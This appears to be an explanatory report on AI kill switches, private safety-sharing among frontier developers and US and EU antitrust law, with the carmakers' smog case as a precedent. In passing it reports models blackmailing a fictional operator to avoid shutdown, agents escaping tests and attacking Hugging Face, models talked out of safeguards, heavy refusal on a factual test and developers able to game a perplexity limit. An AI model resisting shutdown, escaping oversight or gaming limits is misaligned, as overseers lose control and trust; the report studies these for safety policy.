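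AI developers could do the same with kill switches. A common rule might require each developer to be able to stop every copy of a model within ten minutes, even if its main network was down, and to prove it in regular drills. Each developer would build its own switch, as the proposed table-saw rule let manufacturers choose their own mechanism. No AI developer controls a system that all its rivals need, the way Microsoft controls Windows, so a standards body or a government would probably have to set the rule.

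Separate teams that follow one rule can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each program through a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. This suggests that separate switches would be safer than identical ones but less safe than the 1 in 100,000 figure implies. Building five switches also costs more than building one, and a small developer might build its switch badly.

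Microsoft has also been building a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that a fault in one would be less likely to crash the computer. ESET, one of the companies involved, said in 2024 that kernel access must remain an option because security products need it to detect and block future threats. A fault in the new system, however, might affect every product that used it.

Staged updates would limit the damage from a fault in a shared tool. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and withdrawn it before going further, it would have disabled 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But staging works best for faults that are easy to see. An update that stopped a kill switch from working might go unnoticed until someone needed the switch, so developers would have to run a test shutdown at each stage.

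Developers could also keep a second switch of a different design. If all five adopt the shared switch, keep their old ones as backups, and the two designs fail independently, the chance that at least one developer has no working switch is 2 per cent of 41 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent. The chance that all five have no working switch is 1 in 5 million. Both chances are lower than with either design alone, though the second switch adds another way for a mistaken shutdown to happen.

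The backup has to work when the first switch and the systems around it are down. If the main switch works through the company's software, for example, the backup could be a technician who disconnects the network by hand. The technician should not need a password stored on that network, or the company could be locked out like the organisations that could not reach their recovery keys. Most organisations that use AI agents do not yet have even one reliable switch. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time.

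## Sharing within closed groups of AI developers

A developer that discovers a new way past its model's safeguards has reason to warn other developers but to keep the discovery from everyone else. Several of the largest AI companies have therefore begun privately exchanging warnings, testing each other's models and giving chosen partners access to a restricted model. None is known to have given a competitor a working kill switch.

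### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI.

The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as a prompt that gets past safeguards, threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose each of the six companies has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a new kind of attack in its first week. If their chances are independent, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one will notice it and can warn the others.

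Outsiders can see little of how the members use the agreement. In the best-known example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. The three were trying to stop Chinese developers from copying their models this way. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, so sharing this information has some value for safety. But it also protects the three companies' sales and doesn't embarrass the company that shares it, so it is weak evidence that a member would warn the others about its own failures.

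OpenAI had this kind of failure in May and June 2026, when its agents began escaping from tests. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the Forum's other members. Hugging Face, which needed the warning most, was not a member.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results that August. Each company let the other send requests to its models with some surrounding filters relaxed, so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

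Anthropic found that o3, which reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well as its own Claude models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Every model Anthropic examined, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity. This suggests that no developer can count on its model to accept a shutdown when someone uses a kill switch.

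OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to talk out of their safeguards than o3 or o4-mini.

The exchange left out much of what matters in an emergency, including unreleased models, each company's internal monitoring, and its ability to stop an agent. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models better.

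Neither company gave up much, since any paying customer could have run similar tests with the filters on. But each company's access depended on the other's goodwill. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing, but Anthropic would decide what counted as a safety test.

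### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

Glasswing's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models that compete with Claude, but all three had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and they sell access to Claude through their cloud services. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not launch partners. Glasswing therefore shows that Anthropic will share with rivals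 that are also its business partners, which is much easier than sharing with OpenAI.

Partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security and let maintainers of such software apply for access. It promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

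Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos had helped it find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single release. But Bloomberg reported in April that, despite the restrictions on access, a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

Anthropic rented the model to its partners and kept the weights, so it could withdraw access at any time. Losing access would matter less for a tool that finds flaws than for a kill switch, because a repaired program stays repaired. When the Linux Foundation's programmers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including companies outside the group, such as OpenAI. A kill switch rented to a few companies would stop only those companies' agents, and it could fail them in an emergency if its owner had withdrawn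 it or gone out of business.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body to set rules for frontier developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the companies were discussing one before 12 September, when Amodei urged developers to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

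Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its proposed tasks:

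- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- set the qualifications that independent auditors need

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group think the center has too few resources.

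Candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had already approached Krishnan, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on the list for chair. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of the people on these lists had not been contacted, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

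As of the beginning of December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or said who would pay for it. The news aggregator Archyde has reported a launch, but no company statement seems to confirm it.

The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. It gets most of its income from the firms it oversees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

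SAFA would have no such law behind it. The companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. According to 李, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus first. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. A developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with it. INPO also began as a private body, but the nuclear regulator could close a plant that ignored its advice.

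Some critics doubt that the industry should police itself. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public worries without solving the problem.

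SAFA would set rules and help check compliance, but none of its reported tasks involves giving developers safety tools. Each developer would still have to build its own kill switch.

SAFA might still spread knowledge through its incident reports. How much would depend on who received them, how quickly and in how much detail, and the companies haven't publicly settled any of this. If SAFA also tested models, it would learn which safeguards worked at several companies and could tell other companies without naming the sources. This would be closer to sharing a method than a tool, though the method may be enough for a rival.

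### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

SAFA's rules would govern how developers test models and report problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers also agree not to train models beyond a common limit until people could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. His example of the progress required was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

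The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. The table gives OpenAI's scores, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

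| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which OpenAI expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

By publishing these scores, OpenAI shared information with its competitors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong's model of an AI race, this information would make the race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it would make restraint easier, because a rival could see that OpenAI was not secretly building up a lead. Rivals would have to trust the figures for that to work, and outsiders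 cannot verify them because they come from tests on OpenAI's private code.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −1,040 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first company's model scores 0.80, while the second's scores 0.65 and seems to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment would not be hard. The companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training, which a standards body could keep.

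A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training, for example to reason step by step, can greatly improve a model's abilities without improving its score. In OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released almost three years apart, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, which would help if those tests caught what perplexity missed.

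Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, argued that a developer could also deliberately worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. He would prefer to limit computing power. Such a limit is closer to the rule in Gan's model, where three developers agreed on the share of their computing power they could spend on making models more capable.

Altman endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki did not name the first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when Pachocki published it. OpenAI followed up on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI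 did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Any agreement between competitors to hold back their products would also have to comply with antitrust law.

Common limits could change a developer's reasons for sharing safety tools. Suppose every developer has stopped at the limit and one of them invents a monitor good enough to justify going further. If nobody may proceed until the whole industry has such a monitor, the inventor has to share it to move ahead. If each developer may proceed as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, the inventor can keep the monitor and move ahead while its rivals wait. OpenAI's wording seems closer to the second rule. Sharing the kill switch in the earlier example cost its owner $150 million, and keeping a monitor that every rival needed would probably be worth far more. An agreement on limits may therefore need to settle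 the terms for sharing such tools in advance.

### Small companies and open models

Companies outside these groups could end up following rules that their largest competitors wrote. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be part of SAFA's first round of assessments. SAFA could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. 李 also cites unnamed people in the industry who fear that this would create a barrier to entry and keep open-model developers from helping to write the standards.

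Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader version of this objection in 2023. He accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling the technology. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so it had a commercial reason to object. The three men he accused hold senior posts at the companies planning SAFA, so they also have a commercial interest in the rules.

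Rules that are expensive to follow can favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.025 per cent of yearly revenue from a developer that earned $20 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earned $50 million. SAFA could reduce this problem by exempting weaker models, which most small developers make, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

A rule that every developer must be able to stop all copies of its model would in effect ban publishing weights, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. Lower fees would not solve this problem for open-model developers. Google and OpenAI have some reason to notice it, since both have published the weights of some models, but they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. OpenAI says that common standards should accommodate different technical approaches, but it does not say how the standards would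 apply to published weights.

The main argument for closed groups is that some information is too dangerous to share with everyone. Anthropic took this view when it restricted Mythos, and David Krueger similarly warned that OpenAI's published classifiers could help attackers. The argument is strong for an unpatched software flaw or a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards. It is much weaker for the definition of a reportable incident or the qualifications of an auditor, since an attacker gains almost nothing from either. SAFA could therefore publish its draft rules for public comment while keeping particular warnings private.

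Most warnings do not need to stay private for long. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A group of AI developers could use a similar deadline, although some weaknesses in models have no reliable fix and might need to stay private for longer.

Small size is not a good reason to exclude a developer from private warnings either. A company that publishes powerful models, as Mistral of France does, may need a warning as much as any member of the Forum. In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes a commitment to provide early warnings. The companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also two much smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere of Canada, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.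 Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The signatories have not made clear how they would enforce the commitments, so the call is not yet evidence that a wider group can keep a secret or act on a warning.

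## Antitrust law, from the carmakers' smog agreement to AI safety

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to let one another use their pollution-control patents free of charge. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used their cooperation to delay the technology. The case matters to AI developers because antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to do together, even for the sake of safety.

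### The 1955 agreement

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars were a major cause of smog. On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licence, an agreement in which companies let each other use their patents. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973) recounts that they also agreed to exchange all their technical data on the devices the licence covered, through a committee of their trade association. Manuel Real was the federal judge who handled many of the later lawsuits. In principle, a device that one company invented could now be fitted to the others' cars, much as Volvo's belt could after Volvo opened its patent.

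Real wrote that the cross-licence itself broke no antitrust law. What came with it caused the trouble. The companies had agreed not to publish development data, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all of them consented. Fifteen states alleged further terms in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). According to the states, the carmakers had also agreed to:

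- install new equipment only on a common date
- assess outside inventors' patents jointly
- insist that if an outsider licensed a patent to one of them, the others would get equally good terms
- restrict publicity about their research

Terms like these leave a company little reward for innovating before its rivals. A carmaker that invented a better device would pay for the research but could not charge its rivals for the patent, advertise its progress or put the device on its own cars before they did.

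Outside inventors would have lost too. Suppose a carmaker would pay an inventor $8 a car for a device that gave it a year's head start over its rivals, but only $5 without the head start. If the rivals must get the same terms and install the device on the same day, the inventor can get only $5. If the carmakers also decide together what the patent is worth, the inventor can't seek a better offer from another carmaker.

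D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's case for joint research does not apply to smog devices. A smog device made a car more expensive, but the buyer got only a tiny share of the cleaner air. Carmakers who planned together therefore had reason to do as little as regulators would accept. A kill switch that interrupts profitable work could give AI developers a similar reason to develop it slowly.

### The lawsuit and what it left unproved

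The Justice Department filed its suit on 10 January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The suit focused on a device that captures "blow-by", the unburned fuel that leaks past an engine's pistons, and feeds it back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost buyers only $5 to $10, according to TIME. All the companies fitted it from the 1963 models onwards, but the Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

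The states alleged, more specifically, that the carmakers agreed in 1961 to hold the device back outside California until the 1963 models, although at least some companies had been willing to install it on the 1962 models. A year's delay would have affected millions of cars.

The government also accused executives of lying when they claimed they could not fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. According to the suit, the carmakers fitted them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. If that is right, inventors who had not joined the agreement helped to end the delay.

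The carmakers denied everything. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, which the government itself had encouraged.

No court decided whether the carmakers had broken antitrust law. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, as the US District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. After eight months of negotiation, the government and the carmakers settled the civil case through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The court entered it on 29 October 1969, before any witness had testified. Several states and cities wanted the carmakers to admit liability, which would have helped the states and cities claim damages, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms. The US Supreme Court (1970) upheld the district court's ruling the following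 March.

The later suits did not settle the facts either. Dozens of states, cities and other plaintiffs asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to old cars at the companies' expense. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices they already had, but the plaintiffs conceded they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. He dismissed 34 cases in 1973 because smog was a public nuisance, while antitrust law protects competition. A ruling published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1976) rejected similar demands because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense".

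The smog case is therefore good evidence that a sharing agreement could slow a safety technology and of how it could do so, though the evidence for the size of the delay in this case is weak. Real called the results of the carmakers' cooperation "less than spectacular", but he was not comparing them with what the companies would have achieved separately. The case also showed that antitrust law could stop an agreement to delay a technology without requiring anyone to repair the damage.

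### What the decree banned

Besides forbidding delay, the decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their pollution-control technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary accompanying Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. The decree was a remedy for one harmful kind of cooperation, but it also restricted exchanges that might have been useful.

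The Justice Department agreed to relax the decree in 1981. Judge Jesse Curtis set that deal aside because the department had skipped the required public procedure, but he approved a new version the next year. The *Modified Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) still banned agreements to delay pollution controls or limit each company's choice of installation date. It expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research.

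The companies now had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to cross-license future patents, restrict publicity or value an outsider's patents together. They also had to license their older shared patents free to anyone who asked. This was a stronger remedy than the compulsory licence in the Clean Air Act, under which the owner is paid. These terms were due to expire in November 1987.

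AI developers could apply the 1982 decree's distinction. They could develop a kill switch together while each company stays free to install it early, describe it publicly and build a better one.

### How US law judges agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

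Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without weighing any benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst of them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually judge joint research this way because it can produce something that none of the companies would have made alone.

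Safety is a limited defence in antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Under the rule of reason, a group may argue that its agreement improves competition, but not that competition is itself too dangerous. An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing causes accidents would be making much the same argument as the engineers. A developer defending a jointly built kill switch could instead argue that it gave customers a better product.

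The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, and states and private companies can also sue. A developer could therefore persuade the federal authorities that its agreement was harmless and still have to defend it in a lawsuit brought by a customer. A private plaintiff that wins normally gets three times its losses.

### Which kinds of AI cooperation are risky

The legal risk depends more on what developers promise one another than on whether the subject is safety.

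| Action | Example | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away a tool | Publishing a kill switch for anyone to use | Very low | Demanding that recipients limit their products |
| Exchanging warnings | Describing how an agent escaped from a test | Low | Including prices or release dates |
| Adopting a common standard | Requiring every member to test its kill switch | Low to moderate | Using the standard to exclude a rival |
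| Agreeing to delay a product | Holding back models until all members have a monitor | High | Having no legal requirement to pause |

A developer that publishes a kill switch is acting alone, so there is normally no agreement for a court to condemn. Giving the switch to a single rival is also usually legally safe if the rival remains free to do as it likes. But if the gift came with conditions, as in a pact like Stafford and Trager's, where the recipient gives up one kind of technology, a court might decide it was made in exchange for a promise not to compete.

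A single company can generally choose whom it helps, so it could refuse to share safety tools with an unsafe competitor, which is the punishment Han and colleagues modelled. But if several companies agreed to withhold a kill switch from the same competitor, that competitor could accuse them of a boycott, as SawStop accused its rivals.

Warnings carry the least antitrust risk when they contain only technical facts. If OpenAI had told its competitors in June 2026 that agents were escaping through a software flaw, those companies could have checked their own systems without learning anything about OpenAI's business plans. If it had added that the problem would delay its next model until March, they would have known they could postpone their own releases without losing customers.

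Requests to shut something down are harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI asks Anthropic to stop serving an agent that has moved to Claude. If Anthropic had agreed to act on such requests, it would have to turn away a paying customer because a rival asked. A court would probably accept this for an agent attacking a hospital, especially if Anthropic checked the facts and made its own decision. It would be much less likely to accept a promise to cut off any customer a competitor named.

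A standard can do harm even if it addresses a genuine danger. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a cutoff, a kind of kill switch that stopped a boiler's burner when the water ran low. An executive of the leading cutoff manufacturer helped run the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler safety code. He helped obtain a letter from the society that cast doubt on Hydrolevel's design, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The planned standards body for frontier AI would run the same risk if one developer's staff could decide that a rival's kill switch was inadequate.

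### Agreements on pace

Agreements to slow development carry most of the antitrust risk. Felstead analyses four versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, because courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely for watching each other and acting alike. If developers sign a contract to pause together, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the contract as an illegal limit on output.

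In another version, each developer hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. The developers make no contract with one another, but one company's failed test still stops the others' work. Felstead thinks that independent, objective tests would help the developers argue for the more lenient rule of reason. They could point out that courts allow sports teams to agree on the rules of a game because there would be no game otherwise. The comparison is not very strong, since AI companies can sell models without agreeing when to stop.

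In the last version, developers do not break antitrust law by pausing, because the law requires them to pause.

OpenAI's charter raises a related problem. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would probably need the other company's agreement to assist it. The two promises together might therefore amount to an illegal deal to reduce output. The charter is vague about when the commitment applies, so the problem may never arise.

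Pachocki's proposal that developers stop training at a common limit would face the same difficulty if they adopted it by contract, but sharing the monitor that would let them all train further would not.

### Protection that already exists

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for research and extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit over the notified work can recover only actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of three times those losses.

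The Act would suit several developers who wanted to design and test a kill switch together. It does not cover exchanges of prices or other commercial information that the research doesn't require, and it would not protect a promise to delay releasing models. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards, but not to the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures and balance the interests of those affected. A body run by three frontier developers might not qualify unless it gave smaller companies a real say.

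In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They considered properly designed exchanges unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since a description of malicious software reveals nothing about prices or business plans. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for technical warnings about AI, but not for discussions about how fast to develop it.

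The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by creating an antitrust exemption. Private companies may exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a security flaw, and "defensive measures", which detect, prevent or limit such threats. They may also help each other respond. The exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets or sharing future business plans.

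This law could arguably cover some kill switches. A program that stops an agent from breaking into computers fits the definition of a defensive measure fairly well. The definition excludes measures that disable somebody else's system without permission, so the exemption is more likely to cover a switch that each developer runs on its own systems than one that lets a developer shut down its rivals' systems. A warning about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would probably qualify too, but a warning that a model gives good advice on making biological weapons probably would not, because the danger is not to a computer.

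But the law is temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it with short-term extensions. The latest runs until 11 December 2026, and at the beginning of December Congress did not appear to have renewed it further. If the law expires, companies could still rely on the 2014 policy statement, but it describes only how federal officials expect to use their powers, and a court hearing a private suit would not have to follow it.

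### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

AI developers wanted more legal certainty well before the Hugging Face incident. According to Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on how companies could coordinate on safety. In 2026 it sought an antitrust waiver, which OpenAI believed companies did not need.

OpenAI's position is easy to defend for joint tests and incident reports. It is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's common limits, which would need legal protection more than almost anything else the two companies have discussed. A government rule could provide that protection without a waiver.

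Earlier in 2026, senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, were behind the proposal. Gold's September report said the senators had sought the exemption, which suggests that it ran into trouble in later negotiations. The exemption does not appear to have become law.

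Enforcers from both parties were unenthusiastic. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers might use both to keep out new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

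These officials may be inclined to think the law works because they have spent their careers enforcing it, but their argument fits what developers have done. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange warnings, both without an antitrust exemption. No enforcer is known to have challenged either arrangement.

The smog case also gives some support to Ferguson's suspicion. If the law had exempted the carmakers' agreement because it concerned pollution, the government could not have sued over the alleged delay. An exemption for "AI safety" could likewise protect developers who agreed that none would install an expensive monitor before the others.

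However, developers can reasonably complain that the rules are unclear. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had explained since 2000 what the authorities considered acceptable. Lawyers who cannot predict the outcome of a case tend to advise against meeting with competitors, and if legal approval delays a warning by a month, the warning may arrive after the attack.

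Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a partial answer in September 2026. Mentioning the 2014 cyber statement, he said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting and that the department was considering new guidance. No new guidance on AI safety appears to have come out by the beginning of December.

Developers that want to share a kill switch can first ask the Justice Department, through its business review procedure, whether it intends to challenge their agreement. They could submit a plan listing what they would exchange and what they would keep to themselves. A favourable letter from the department would not bind states or private plaintiffs, but a judge might find it persuasive.

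### What new rules could say

Felstead wants the government to give developers safe harbours, which are rules that protect specified conduct from legal action. As options for discussion, he suggests that Congress consider laws modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators issue guidance using the tools they already have. The safe harbours would cover direct work between developers, including joint tests, incident reports and shared computing power, as well as exchanges through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

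For kill switches, a law based on the 2015 cyber Act could protect the exchange of shutdown programs, designs, test results and failure reports, whether or not the danger involved a computer attack. It would be simple to use because developers could act at once, without filing anything, which matters when an agent is already out of control. They would still be liable if they used the exchange to discuss prices or release dates.

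A law based on the research Act would suit slower projects. Developers building a shared kill switch would tell the authorities who was taking part and what they planned to do. In return, they would face smaller damages if a court later found against them. The government publishes such notices, so competitors and journalists would also learn of the project. That publicity might have exposed the carmakers' agreement much earlier, although a company could still hide an unlawful side deal.

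Either law could borrow safeguards from the 1982 smog decree. It could protect a group only if every member remained free to install the tool early, improve it, publish its own results and buy a competing product. Smaller developers could have a right to join on fair terms. These conditions would place little burden on honest participants and would rule out most of the terms the states objected to in the carmakers' agreement.

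The FTC cannot create such an exemption by itself. Its January 2025 policy statement on workers who organise to improve their pay interpreted an exemption that Congress had already passed. Mondaq's analysis uses that example to warn against confusing guidance with exemptions. New guidance would probably be enough for sharing a kill switch, because the legal risk is already low. An agreement among developers to slow down would need an Act of Congress to be reasonably safe from antitrust liability, and Congress would have to decide who could end the slowdown if it stopped serving the public.

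### European law

Similarly, Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. It permits some that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains.

A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. According to the regulation, these agreements bring the greatest benefits when the partners contribute different skills or assets. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 57 per cent of business use in 2025, which would put them well over the limit if officials counted sales of models. They might qualify if officials counted only shutdown tools, which neither company sells as a main product. An agreement outside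 the regulation can still be legal, but the companies have to justify it themselves.

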